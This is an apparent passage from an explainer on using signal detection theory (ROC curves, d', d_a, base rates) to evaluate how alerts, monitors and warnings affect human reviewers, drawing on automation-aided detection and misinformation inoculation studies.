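Ratings are still worth collecting, as long as researchers use only their order and ignore the numbers themselves. Suppose a reviewer rates 100 flawed and 100 sound outputs from 1 (surely sound) to 6 (surely flawed):

| Rating | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs | 40 | 20 | 17 | 12 | 7 | 4 |
| Sound outputs | 4 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 20 | 40 |
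| Hit rate if this rating or higher means "reject" | 40% | 60% | 77% | 89% | 96% | 100% |
| False-alarm rate on the same rule | 4% | 11% | 23% | 40% | 60% | 100% |

If the reviewer rejected only the outputs rated 6, the hit rate would be 40 percent and the false-alarm rate 4 percent. Rejecting the 5s as well would raise them to 60 and 11 percent. Each step down the scale lowers the criterion and adds a point to the ROC curve, so one session shows what the reviewer would do at several levels of suspicion. The reviewer in the opening example is on this curve both before and after the warning, and the manager could have seen this with ratings from before the warning.

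Researchers can estimate the AUC by joining the points with straight lines and measuring the area underneath. This gives 0.84 here, slightly less than the 0.86 under the smooth curve, because the straight lines run below the curve between points. The shortfall is much larger with only one point. The area is then (1 + H − F)/2, which equals percent correct when there are as many flawed items as sound ones. An AUC calculated this way from yes-or-no decisions therefore has the same flaw as the difference score.

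### What d' assumes

A d' calculated from a single pair of rates is accurate only if both bell curves are normal and have the same spread. Flaws range from glaring to nearly invisible, so flawed outputs may well vary more than sound ones. Suppose their curve is 25 percent wider. A reviewer with a demanding criterion might catch 50 percent of flaws with 7 percent false alarms, which gives a d' of about 1.5. If the reviewer became more suspicious, the rates might rise to 79 and 31 percent, and d' would fall to about 1.3. The reviewer would seem to have become worse at telling flawed outputs from sound ones, even though only the criterion had moved.

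Brady and colleagues give a more extreme example. Tim recognises 900 of 1,000 pictures he has seen and wrongly claims to have seen 500 of 1,000 new ones. For John, the numbers are 800 and 150. John's d' is higher (1.88 against 1.28), and he also does better on the other common measures. But Tim has the better memory. If he demanded as much evidence as John before saying he had seen a picture, he would have 850 hits and only 100 false alarms, which is better than John on both. One hit rate and one false-alarm rate from each man aren't enough to show this.

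Ratings make it possible to check the assumption. If both curves are normal, a plot of z(H) against z(F) for the points on the ROC curve is a straight line. Its slope, s, is the spread of the sound curve divided by the spread of the flawed one, so equal spreads give a slope of 1. In memory experiments the slope is typically about 0.8. An adjusted version of d' takes the slope into account:

d_a = √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

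In the example with the wider curve, s is 0.8 and d_a is about 1.33 at both criteria. Levi and colleagues also tested d_a in a large memory experiment, where they changed only the participants' impression of how many test items were old. This is much like giving a reviewer a general warning. A valid measure should then show a difference in discrimination only about 5 percent of the time, by chance. Only d_a met that standard across sample sizes. The difference score and d' both produced too many false findings.

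The AUC is safer than d' when researchers have ratings and don't know the shapes of the curves, but it covers every criterion, including ones no organisation would use. If two ROC curves cross, the one with the smaller area may still be better at the low false-alarm rates that matter in practice, so it's worth looking at the curves themselves.

Brady and colleagues recommend forced choice for researchers who only want to measure memory. In a study of review, people would see one flawed and one sound output and say which is flawed. General suspicion can't help them, because they must pick exactly one. For the same reason, the method can't show whether an alert makes people more suspicious, so a study of alerts also needs ordinary accept-or-reject decisions.

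### Perfect scores

Reviewers who see few flawed outputs often catch all of them or none. This makes d' impossible to calculate, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. The usual solution is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to each of the four counts (hits, misses, false alarms and correct acceptances). A reviewer who catches 10 of 10 flaws and wrongly rejects 1 of 10 sound outputs has corrected rates of 10.5/11 and 1.5/11, which give a d' of about 2.8.

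The main alternative to the log-linear correction changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of items behind the rate. *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995) compared the two in simulations. The log-linear correction was usually closer to the true d' and always underestimated it, while the alternative could overestimate or underestimate it. Neither works well for very suspicious reviewers. With a true d' of 1, a false-alarm rate of 95 percent and 100 trials, the alternative gave an average estimate of only 0.56.

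The number of items also affects d'. After the log-linear correction, a perfect reviewer has a d' of 3.4 with 10 flawed and 10 sound outputs, but 4.7 with 50 of each. Comparing a short test before an alert with a longer one after it could therefore show an improvement even if the reviewer's ability to tell flawed outputs from sound ones hadn't changed. Peh and colleagues advise estimating d' across several checking tasks, since each contains few errors.

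### Design choices that decide the result

No formula can make up for a shortage of sound items. Players of *Bad News* each rated only nine posts, seven fake and two true, so each player's AUC depended on just 14 pairings of a true post with a fake one. The average across more than 1,200 players is much more reliable than any one player's score. For a reviewer who flags 77 percent of flawed outputs and 23 percent of sound ones, a test with 100 flawed and 10 sound outputs gives a d' with a standard error of about 0.46. With the same total split into 55 of each, the standard error falls to about 0.26.

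The items reviewers judge before and after an alert should be equally hard. If the flaws in the second batch are easier to spot, d' will rise even if the alert has no effect. Reusing the first batch doesn't solve this, because people remember it. Researchers can instead give half the reviewers batch A first and the other half batch B first. They also need a group that never gets the alert, since practice alone can improve judgment.

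The base rate can even determine whether an alert seems to help or harm. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of how an AI model judges damaged buildings, notes that if most test cases are dangerous, a model that calls buildings dangerous more readily can become more accurate without getting better at telling dangerous buildings from safe ones. In the opening example, the warning would have raised accuracy from 77 to 83 percent if 80 percent of the outputs had been flawed, but lowered it from 77 to 61 percent if only 5 percent had been.

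A realistic base rate also matters for how reviewers behave. A flagged output is much less likely to be flawed when flaws are rare, so people who learn to trust flags in the lab, on a set where half the outputs are flawed, may trust them far too much at work. But a realistic set has to be large. At a base rate of 5 percent, it takes 1,000 outputs to get 50 flawed ones. One compromise is to measure discrimination with a balanced set and the criterion with a realistic one.

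Researchers should analyze flagged and unflagged items separately, because pooling them measures how well the reviewer and monitor discriminate together, which can improve while the reviewer's own discrimination stays the same. With the good monitor described earlier, a reviewer who copied every flag without reading anything would have a pooled d' of 1.68, higher than the careful reviewer's 1.5 without flags. The pooled figure is the right one for deciding whether to buy the monitor, but it can't show whether anyone is still examining the outputs.

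A study that analyzes flagged and unflagged outputs separately also needs a comparison group. A monitor may flag mostly obvious flaws, so reviewers might do better on flagged outputs even without seeing the flags. To account for this, the study can run the monitor on every output, show the flags to a random half of the reviewers, and compare the two halves on the same flagged outputs and on the same unflagged ones.

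The log-linear correction can make it look as if a reviewer discriminates between flawed and sound outputs when they don't. If a reviewer sees 80 flawed and 20 sound outputs, all flagged, and rejects every one, the corrected rejection rates are 80.5/81 for the flawed outputs and 20.5/21 for the sound ones, which give a d' of about 0.5. The raw rates are both 100 percent, which shows that the reviewer did not discriminate at all.

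Pooling reviewers who have different criteria can also understate d'. If two people both have a d' of 1.5, but one has a criterion of +1 and the other −1, their average hit and false-alarm rates are 68 and 32 percent, which give a d' of 0.94. An alert that made some reviewers more suspicious and did not affect others could therefore seem to worsen discrimination. *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024), a plan for reanalysing many experiments, avoids this problem with a statistical model that estimates the changes in d' and c while letting people differ in both. To make the experiments comparable, the plan reduces all ratings to "accurate" or "not accurate", which discards the information that could show whether the curves have equal spread.

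### A checklist for reading a study of alerts

1. Did people judge sound items as well as flawed ones, and do the researchers report both rates?
2. What counts as a hit? In Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, it means calling real news real, so a higher c means more suspicion instead of less.
3. Does the claim of better judgment rest on d', d_a or an AUC from ratings, or only on accuracy or a difference score?
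4. Are there enough items of each kind, and how did the researchers handle rates of 0 and 1?
5. Did people with and without the alert judge equally hard items?
6. How does the share of flawed items compare with the share in real work?
7. If the alert was a flag, do the researchers report flagged and unflagged items separately, next to a group that judged the same items without seeing the flags?
8. If they found no change in discrimination, was the study large enough to detect a useful one?

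## How well do people combine an alert with their own judgement?

When a machine gives people good advice on a difficult judgment, they usually do better than they would alone, but much less well than they could. Papers in this field call such a machine a decision aid, and it does the same job as the monitor in the earlier examples. Researchers build the aid themselves, so they know its d'. To measure the shortfall, they measure each person's d' without help, calculate the best d' the person and the aid could reach together, and compare that with the d' the person achieves with the advice.

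### Sorting dots with a good aid

In three experiments published in 2017, Bartlett and McCarley asked 40, 37 and 36 participants to judge whether blue or orange dots were more common in an image. Each image was a square of about 65,000 tiny dots, split only about 52 to 48, so people working alone made plenty of mistakes. Participants judged 100 images alone and another 100 with an aid that was right 93 percent of the time (a d' of 3). They knew how accurate the aid was, saw its verdict for a second before each image appeared, and learned after every answer whether they had been right.

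In the first experiment, the verdict came with a rating of its strength, such as "Orange 2.14", and a higher rating meant the aid was more likely to be correct. The second experiment had no ratings. The third had ratings and a score, which rose by five points for each correct answer and fell by five for each mistake.

If we treat orange images as the ones to detect, people in the first experiment had an average hit rate of 82 percent and a false-alarm rate of 14 percent without the aid. With it, the hit rate rose to 90 percent and the false-alarm rate fell to 10 percent, so people were not just saying "orange" more often. The aid raised sensitivity (d') by 0.48 in the first experiment, 0.55 in the second and 0.58 in the third.

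These gains in team discrimination are real, but they could have been much larger. Using the best criterion for each of the aid's two verdicts would have raised d' by a further 0.75, 0.65 and 0.66. With ideal use of the ratings, d' would have been about 1.0 higher than what people achieved, although participants in the second experiment had no ratings to use.

Bartlett and McCarley compared the results with seven strategies. The middle column below gives the results of their formulas for a person with a d' of 2, roughly what participants managed alone. The last column is an average over the real participants in all three experiments, so the two columns don't match exactly.

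| Strategy | Team d' if the person's d' is 2 | Participants' actual d' |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip: if the person and the aid disagree, choose between them at random | 2.4 | 0.27 higher |
| Probability matching: follow the aid on a random 93 percent of images | 2.9 | 0.11 lower |
| Best decides: always follow whichever of the two is better | 3.0 | 0.29 lower |
| Say "orange" if either the person or the aid would | 3.1 | 0.46 lower |
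| Use the best criterion for each verdict | 3.3 | 0.69 lower |
| Average the person's evidence and the aid's rating equally | 3.5 | 0.92 lower |
| Weight each by its d' | 3.6 | 1.00 lower |

For a typical participant, the "best decides" row means copying the aid every time without looking at the image. People who examined the images did worse than that on average, because they overruled the aid too often when it was right.

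Probability matching came closest to predicting the participants' d'. People often do this in guessing games, where those who know that one option wins 70 percent of the time tend to choose it about 70 percent of the time instead of always. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that designers could use probability matching to predict roughly how much an aid will help. But participants probably weren't matching probabilities, because they agreed with the aid less consistently than a probability matcher would.

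### Why do people fall short?

Participants shifted their criteria in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. Bartlett and McCarley estimated an average criterion of −0.54 after the aid signalled "orange" and +0.60 after it signalled "blue", when the best values were −1.19 and +1.19. Other studies of aided detection have found the same thing, and people similarly adjust too little when base rates or payoffs change.

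This pattern fits the contingent criterion model, but it would also appear if people simply copied the aid on some items. Bartlett and McCarley therefore fitted several models to the answers and scored them on a scale where lower is better and a difference of three or more counts as considerable evidence. The contingent criterion model scored 2375. A model in which people who disagree with the aid defer to it a fixed share of the time, with the share set for each person, scored 2374. The coin flip and probability matching models are versions of this one, with shares of 50 and 93 percent. "Best decides" scored much worse, at 2652.

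The deferring model and the contingent criterion model scored equally well, so Bartlett and McCarley chose between them on plausibility. The deferring model fitted well only if people's rates of deferring ranged evenly from never to always. The contingent criterion model required only that nearly everyone shifts their criterion too little, which fits the earlier research. They also proposed a better test, which is to check whether people overrule the aid mainly when the image is clear. They should if they are weighing evidence, but clarity should make no difference if they are deferring at random.

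The size of the shortfall also suggests that shifting too little is not the only cause. By the formulas given earlier, a person who shifts half the ideal amount should still get about three quarters of the possible gain, but these participants got less than half (0.54 out of about 1.23). Inconsistency could explain the difference. Someone who shifts too far on one image and not at all on the next does worse than someone who always shifts by the average amount, and the same is true of a group whose members shift by different amounts.

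*Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) supports this explanation. In its two experiments, people used numerical readings to decide whether a signal was present, and the readings were noisier for some groups than for others. In the best-fitting model, people switch at random between shifting their criterion and simply deferring to the aid. If that is right, telling people to trust a good aid more would solve only part of the problem, because they would still ignore their own evidence whenever they defer.

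### Better aids, more waste

People may handle weaker aids differently from one that is right 93 percent of the time. Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, compared aids that were right 60, 85 and 96 percent of the time. Only the two better aids improved people's discrimination, but people used them very inefficiently, while their use of the 60 percent aid was close to ideal.

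People can use a poor aid efficiently without understanding it especially well, because even the best use of it adds little to their own judgement. For a person with a d' of 2, the formulas give a best possible gain in d' of about 0.04 from the 60 percent aid, 0.64 from the 85 percent aid and 1.66 from the 96 percent aid. Someone who relies mostly on their own judgement therefore loses almost nothing with the 60 percent aid but misses much of the possible gain with the 96 percent aid.

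The 127 participants in *Leaving money on the table* did an easier or harder version of a detection task, with an aid that was either more or less reliable. Every group fell short of the best possible performance, but the shortfall was greatest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. Those are the conditions in which people have most to gain from advice. The paper concludes that people don't increase their reliance on an aid enough when the aid improves or the task gets harder.

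These tasks are simple, and most of the participants in the 2017 experiments were young people at one university, so we can't assume that experts would use an aid as inefficiently. But people don't necessarily do better on more realistic tasks. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), people used their aid even less efficiently than participants in the abstract experiments did.

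*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020) reported that two people working together combine their judgments much more efficiently than a person and an aid do, even though the two people also have to work out whose judgment deserves more weight. Difficulty with the arithmetic therefore probably doesn't fully explain why people combine an aid's judgment with their own less efficiently.

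An organisation that replaces an 85 percent monitor with a 96 percent one should therefore expect its reviewers to improve, but by less than the monitor did. The reviewers and the new monitor together could easily perform worse than the new monitor alone.

### How advice enters a decision

Response times can show more about how people use advice. In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues asked 24 people to make 2,400 decisions each in a simplified air-traffic task. For each decision, participants had eight seconds to judge whether two aircraft on crossing paths would pass within five nautical miles of each other. For half the decisions, an aid that was right 90 percent of the time labelled the pair "conflict" or "non-conflict". People working alone were about as accurate as the aid.

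Correct advice raised accuracy from 89 to 94 percent, while wrong advice lowered it to 73 percent. Because nine out of ten recommendations were correct, overall accuracy rose to about 92 percent. The people who gained most from correct advice also tended to lose most from wrong advice (a correlation of 0.79). We would expect this if people differ mainly in how heavily they rely on the aid rather than in how well they spot its mistakes.

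Strickland and colleagues fitted an evidence accumulation model with two running tallies, one for "conflict" and one for "non-conflict". The first tally to reach its threshold determines the answer. In the fitted model, advice mainly slowed down the tally for the answer it didn't recommend. It sped up the tally for the recommended answer only slightly and hardly changed the thresholds.

The response times fit this account. Correct answers that agreed with the aid took 2.08 seconds, about as long as correct answers on matching decisions without it (2.03 seconds). Correct answers that contradicted the aid took 2.48 seconds, almost half a second longer than on matching decisions without it (2.02 seconds).

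Strickland and colleagues see an advantage in using advice only to hold back the opposite answer, because the person still needs evidence from the screen to reach either threshold. If advice instead drove up the tally for its own answer, it could produce a decision before the person had properly looked at the aircraft. In their data, the people whose accuracy improved most with the aid were those in whom it most strongly held back the opposite answer. A strong push toward the recommended answer was associated with larger losses when the aid was wrong.

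The result also makes response times harder to interpret in studies of alerts. A faster build-up of evidence can mean that an alert has helped someone see more, but here an alert that gave only a verdict changed that rate without showing people anything more of the aircraft. Researchers who find such a change should check what happens when the alert is wrong, because wrong advice should do less damage than it did here if people were really seeing more.

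In this experiment, unlike the cases of under-use, people seem to have relied on the aid too much. The scoring for the cash bonus took away nine points for accepting wrong advice but only one for rejecting correct advice. Participants didn't know these exact figures, but they knew that the first mistake was penalised much more heavily. Under this scoring, the best policy is to lean toward the aid only about a quarter as far as when all mistakes are penalised equally. If we assume equal bell curves, someone following that policy would be right about 84 percent of the time when the advice was wrong, but the participants were right only 73 percent of the time. Whether people under-use or over-use an aid depends partly on how heavily each kind of mistake is penalised, so a study that reports only how often they agreed with the aid can't show which they did.

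A follow-up study, *Automated decision aids* (2023), used the same kind of task with aids that were right 75 or 95 percent of the time. People treated the weaker aid mainly as an adviser. With the stronger one, the advice itself counted as evidence for the recommended answer, so it could more easily trigger a decision. This direct effect was larger in people who said they trusted the aid more. People therefore rely more on better aids, in a way that makes it easier to answer without looking carefully. The dot experiments suggest that, when all mistakes are equally serious, people still rely on better aids too little to get the full benefit.

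### Do graded alerts help?

If people lose so much by overruling a good aid at the wrong moments, it seems natural to replace its yes-or-no verdicts with graded ones that show how certain each verdict is.

The dot experiments give little support to this idea. The aid raised d' by 0.48 when it gave ratings and by 0.55 when it gave only a yes-or-no verdict, shown as a colour. Bartlett and McCarley put the difference at 0.07 in favour of the verdicts, with a 95 percent interval from 0.27 in favour of the ratings to 0.41 in favour of the verdicts. For a person with a d' of 2, perfect use of the ratings would raise d' by about 0.34 more than perfect use of the verdicts. People therefore probably didn't get all of that extra benefit, but they could have got some of it.

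Weighting the ratings ideally would have been hard, but Bartlett and McCarley suggest an easy rule that would have worked nearly as well, following the aid when its rating is high and ignoring it otherwise. With a cutoff of about 0.6, a person with a d' of 2 would reach a team d' of about 3.4, which is better than anyone could do with yes-or-no verdicts. The person would use their own judgment on only about one in six images. Participants practiced with the aid on 50 images and got feedback throughout, but apparently few found such a rule. Bartlett and McCarley suspect that people ignored the ratings to save effort.

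Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, tested whether presenting the same information differently would make it easier to understand and use. People sorting dots with an aid that was 93 percent accurate performed about equally well with every format, and far below the best possible level. Some participants saw a raw value, some a likelihood ratio and some a confidence rating. In a further experiment, the aid gave its confidence in words, with or without a visual display.

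Two studies of more realistic tasks found no benefit from graded alerts. Student pilots in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* watched for conflicts with other aircraft while doing a tracking task, and a three-level alert gave them no benefit over a two-level one. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, found that a graded alarm led to worse discrimination than a yes-or-no alarm when the system was 90 percent reliable, with no significant difference at 70 or 80 percent. That result is weak evidence of harm because the study had only six people at each level of reliability.

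The best evidence in favour of graded alerts comes from a different kind of task. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, had 44 students run a simulated chemical plant. They calculated orders for chemicals while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product, 30 percent of which were faulty. For each alert, they had to decide whether to repair the container. All the systems had a d' of 1.7 and gave 68 alerts per 100 containers, but they divided the alerts into one, two or three levels:

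| Alarm system | Alerts at each level | Share that were correct | Alerts that people acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | 68 red | 43% | 38 |
| Three-stage (including "ok") | 16 red, 52 yellow | 88%, 29% | 16 red, 12 yellow |
| Four-stage (including "ok") | 16 red, 18 amber, 34 yellow | 88%, 50%, 18% | 16 red, 12 amber, 1 yellow |

People made the fewest wrong decisions with the four-stage system and the most with the yes-or-no alarm. They understood the levels and acted on them. The improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs, but the number of faulty containers they missed did not fall significantly.

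Unlike the people sorting dots, these participants had no evidence of their own, because they couldn't inspect the containers. Someone facing 68 identical red lights, fewer than half of them correct, can only guess which ones to act on, so any further detail from the alarm system is bound to help. People sorting dots had trouble combining their own evidence with the aid's. The chemical-plant result is therefore a good reason to show graded scores to people who must act on alerts without checking them, or who use the scores to decide what to check first. It is weak evidence on whether scores help a reviewer who reads every output.

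Even in the plant, the extra levels may not have caused the improvement. People using the four-stage system acted on most red and amber alerts and ignored nearly all the yellow ones, as if it were a yes-or-no alarm with a stricter threshold. *Do we really need more stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2019) tested this by adding such an alarm to the comparison. The strict yes-or-no alarm and the four-stage system both improved team discrimination compared with the original, more easily triggered alarm, but the three-stage system did not.

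The strict alarm also led to the fewest misses by the person and the system together, even though the alarm itself missed more faulty containers than the other systems did. People can catch more problems with an alarm that sounds less often if they take it seriously. So before adding confidence levels to a monitor, it's worth testing whether raising its threshold for flags would work as well.

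## Do warnings and labels help people tell true news from false?

Researchers have tested both general warnings about false news, which resemble the notices that a chatbot can make things up, and labels on particular stories. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton, Blair and colleagues compared the two in an experiment with 2,994 Americans in May 2017.

A control group of 433 saw no headlines. The other 2,561 people each rated nine political headlines, three true and six false, from 1 ("not at all accurate") to 4 ("very accurate"). About half of them first read a general warning with tips for spotting false news, modelled on one that Facebook had shown its users. Whether or not they read the warning, about a third saw "Disputed" tags on four of the six false headlines, another third saw "Rated false" tags on four of them, and the rest saw no tags. True headlines never carried a tag.

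| Change in average rating | Tagged false headlines | Untagged false headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning alone | – | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| "Disputed" tags alone | −0.24 | +0.02 | +0.06 |
| "Rated false" tags alone | −0.34 | +0.04 | +0.03 |

The general warning lowered belief in true headlines at least as much as in false ones. Both drops were statistically significant but small, about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the difference between them was not significant. Average ratings are a poor measure of how well people tell true headlines from false ones, but these suggest that the warning made people more suspicious and give no sign that it helped them tell the difference.

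The tags had larger effects, and only on the headlines that carried them. Without tags, people rated false headlines as at least somewhat accurate 29 percent of the time. A "Disputed" tag reduced this to 19 percent and a "Rated false" tag to 16 percent. Ratings of untagged headlines changed slightly, which could easily be due to chance.

These tags were never wrong, so anyone who knew that would have rejected every tagged headline. Nobody told the participants how reliable the tags were, but the result still resembles the dot experiments, where people under-used good aids. Because no true headline had a tag, the experiment couldn't show whether people can tell a correct tag from a mistaken one.

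The warning also did not lower ratings of true headlines among people who saw "Rated false" tags, where the warned group rated them 0.02 points higher than the unwarned group. Perhaps people who have been told to be suspicious trust unmarked stories more when they can see that someone is marking the false ones. But this was one of many comparisons, and the similar difference for "Disputed" tags was not significant.

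Other common messages have the same side effect. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested three kinds of message on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong: fact-checks, news coverage of misinformation, and tips for spotting fake news. They also tested a redesigned version of each, meant to cause less general distrust. For example, the redesigned tips taught people to look for bias in the news instead of falsehood.

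Almost all the messages reduced belief in false claims, but in the United States and Poland they generally reduced belief in true claims too. In Hong Kong, beliefs changed in similar directions, but the changes were mostly not significant. The redesigned messages did little or no better than the originals. When the researchers questioned the American participants again a week later, both effects had disappeared.

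Most people may already be slightly too suspicious of news. *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) summarises 303 results from 67 papers covering 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of those results, but made more errors on true news than on false news in 203.

Two thirds of the headlines in Clayton and colleagues' experiment were false, but most news people see in everyday life is true. As with rare flaws in AI outputs, even a small drop in belief in true news can therefore lead people to reject many more true stories than the additional false ones they catch.

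### Can training do better than a warning?

Psychological inoculation warns people that someone may try to manipulate them, then shows them weakened examples of the manipulation and also teaches them how to refute those examples. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines.

The best-known version is *Bad News*, an online game in which players spend about 15 minutes running a fake news operation. They try to gain followers with six techniques, including impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories. *Go Viral!*, a five-minute game about COVID-19, covers three techniques. Unlike a general warning, these games teach people what to look for, so they might help them tell true news from false.

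Early studies reported that players became better at spotting misinformation, but some of these studies left true stories out of the main analysis. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed the data from five papers using ROC curves. The table gives some of the results. The suspicion index runs from −1 (a strong lean towards calling everything true) to +1 (a strong lean towards calling everything false). Where people took several later tests, the "after" figures are averages.

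| What people did between tests | Number of people | AUC before and after | Suspicion index before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, with two famous true stories | 13,564 | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
| *Bad News*, with more obscure true stories | 96 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| *Tetris*, same stories as the row above | 102 | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| *Bad News*, with tests over 13 weeks | 58 | 0.88, 0.88 | −0.16, 0.14 |
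| *Tetris*, with tests over 13 weeks | 60 | 0.87, 0.86 | −0.21, −0.14 |
| *Go Viral!* | 1,771 | 0.89, 0.90 | 0.03, 0.13 |

Suspicion rose clearly after each game in the table, while discrimination changed little. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham then combined all the results and compared the games with the control conditions, which were *Tetris* or no game. The games raised suspicion by 0.41 standard deviations more than the controls. The difference for discrimination was only 0.08 standard deviations and was not significant.

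The largest study found better discrimination, but Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that its choice of stories explains the result. One of its two true items was that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border, and the other was about Brexit. Before the game, people rated the reliability of these items at 6.1 out of 7 on average, and a game is unlikely to make anyone doubt such familiar news. The researchers had invented the false items, which were easier to doubt. A game that only made people more suspicious could therefore seem to affect only false news. A later study used less familiar true items, such as a report that Super Bowl television ratings were at a ten-year low, and players became more suspicious of those too.

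The index could shift because players demanded more proof before believing a story, or because the game made all stories seem less true while players kept the same standard of proof. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out that both explanations fit the data. Either way, players believe both true and false stories less.

However, their data are too imprecise to support their title. The statistics they report give a 95 percent interval of about −0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations for the games' effect on discrimination, which is compatible with either no benefit or a useful one.

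### Why do the reanalyses disagree?

The larger reanalysis by Simchon and colleagues, which covered 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, reached the opposite conclusion. It found that both games and videos consistently made people better at telling true news from false without making them more suspicious.

A preprint, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, supports the critics. It pooled individual participants' data from 30 experiments with 30,530 people that tested several ways of preparing people for misinformation. Inoculation and media literacy training did not improve discrimination but made people readier to call news false. Only financial incentives improved discrimination, without changing how readily people called news false.

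Simchon and colleagues may not disagree much with Modirrousta-Galian and Higham about how well people tell true news from false, because a modest gain would fit both sets of results. Their findings on suspicion are harder to reconcile, since Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found a clear increase while Simchon and colleagues found none.

The choice of studies probably explains part of this. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham examined only two games, while Simchon and colleagues included videos and many more experiments. A short video about one technique might cause less general distrust than a game in which people spend 15 minutes inventing fake news. But Simchon and colleagues report no increase in suspicion for games either, so the videos can't be the whole explanation.

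The studies also use different statistical models. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham calculated an AUC for each person, then divided the average change by the spread between people. When each person has rated only two or three true stories, much of that spread is measurement noise, which makes a real improvement look small. In the largest study, for example, the AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.91, or only 0.17 standard deviations. If the ratings of true and false stories follow bell curves of equal width, that is a rise in d' from about 1.66 to 1.90, which would be worth having if it were genuine. Simchon and colleagues used a hierarchical model, which analyses all the experiments together and can separate noise from real differences between people. That is a good reason to prefer their approach for estimating effect size, but no model can correct for badly chosen stories.

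The choice of stories could matter even more in the larger reanalysis. Inoculation teaches people to recognise techniques, so it will help them tell true from false in a test where only the false stories use those techniques. Suppose, using invented numbers, that emotional language appears in 60 percent of a test's false stories and 10 percent of its true ones. Noticing it then makes the odds that a story is false six times as high. If the figures in a real news feed are 40 and 30 percent, noticing it makes the odds only 1.3 times as high. People could learn the lesson perfectly and do well on the test, yet become almost no better at judging the news they actually read.

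Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, cite research showing that reputable newspapers covered COVID-19 in highly polarised terms. Polarising language is one of the techniques that *Bad News* teaches players to associate with fake news, so the game may also make them suspicious of true news.

Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, points out that all 33 experiments in Simchon and colleagues' reanalysis came from the same extended research group. Combining them won't remove any flaw they share, such as false stories with unrealistically clear warning signs. Stafford still considers the reanalysis a reason to think better of inoculation, and notes that it was preregistered and has open data.

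But the research group alone can't explain the disagreement, because the data that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed also came from the developers of inoculation and their colleagues.

### What happens in new experiments?

New data from other laboratories should help more than another reanalysis. Stafford counts Hoes and colleagues' experiment as independent support for the critics, but the experiment shows only that other messages about misinformation can also reduce belief in true claims. It didn't test inoculation or use signal detection theory.

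An Indian study of 1,002 people found an unusually large benefit from *Bad News*, with discrimination improving by 0.45 standard deviations. But everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and a different set after it, so the second set might have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues gave the same headlines to 150 Indian adults and reversed the order of the two sets for about half of them. The average AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it, and suspicion didn't change significantly either.

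Easier headlines don't fully explain the original result, because even the people who saw the sets in the original order showed no improvement. The new study was also designed to detect a change of 0.30 standard deviations or more, so it was too small to detect a minor benefit reliably. The researchers were independent of the game's developers, but two of them had written the critical reanalysis.

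Seabrooke and colleagues also list results from other groups. Graham and colleagues tested 353 Canadian undergraduates and found that *Bad News* changed suspicion but not discrimination. Axelsson and colleagues studied 516 Swedish school students, whose average AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.91 after the game. Seabrooke and colleagues call this a negligible effect of 0.06 standard deviations, but that figure is too small. With averages this high, the standard deviation between students can't be more than about 0.34, so a rise of 0.04 must be at least 0.12 standard deviations. The same rise would be an improvement of about 0.3 in d'. However, the Swedish study had no control group, so practice or familiarity with the stories could have produced some of the improvement.

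Inoculation may also help less when nobody asks people to look for manipulation. There is substantial evidence that inoculated people recognise manipulation techniques better when researchers test them directly. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) examined whether this carries over to a more realistic setting and found little benefit.

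An older review by Lu and colleagues (2023) reported that inoculation improves people's ability to tell true information from false. Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) have since raised serious concerns about the review's methods in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*. Seabrooke and colleagues add that in the studies covered by both Lu's review and the critical reanalysis, Lu's results also appear to show people trusting real news less.

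On this evidence, *Bad News* probably often increases suspicion, at least for a while. It may also make people a little better at telling true news from false, but the improvement seems to depend heavily on the stories in the test. The videos did better in Simchon and colleagues' analysis, but they need the same scrutiny from independent groups.

### Practice with true stories

One possible reason for the extra suspicion is that *Bad News* teaches people a lot about false news and very little about true news. Players learn what manipulation looks like, but the game doesn't correct them when they see manipulation that isn't there. Feedback on both true and false stories could solve this.

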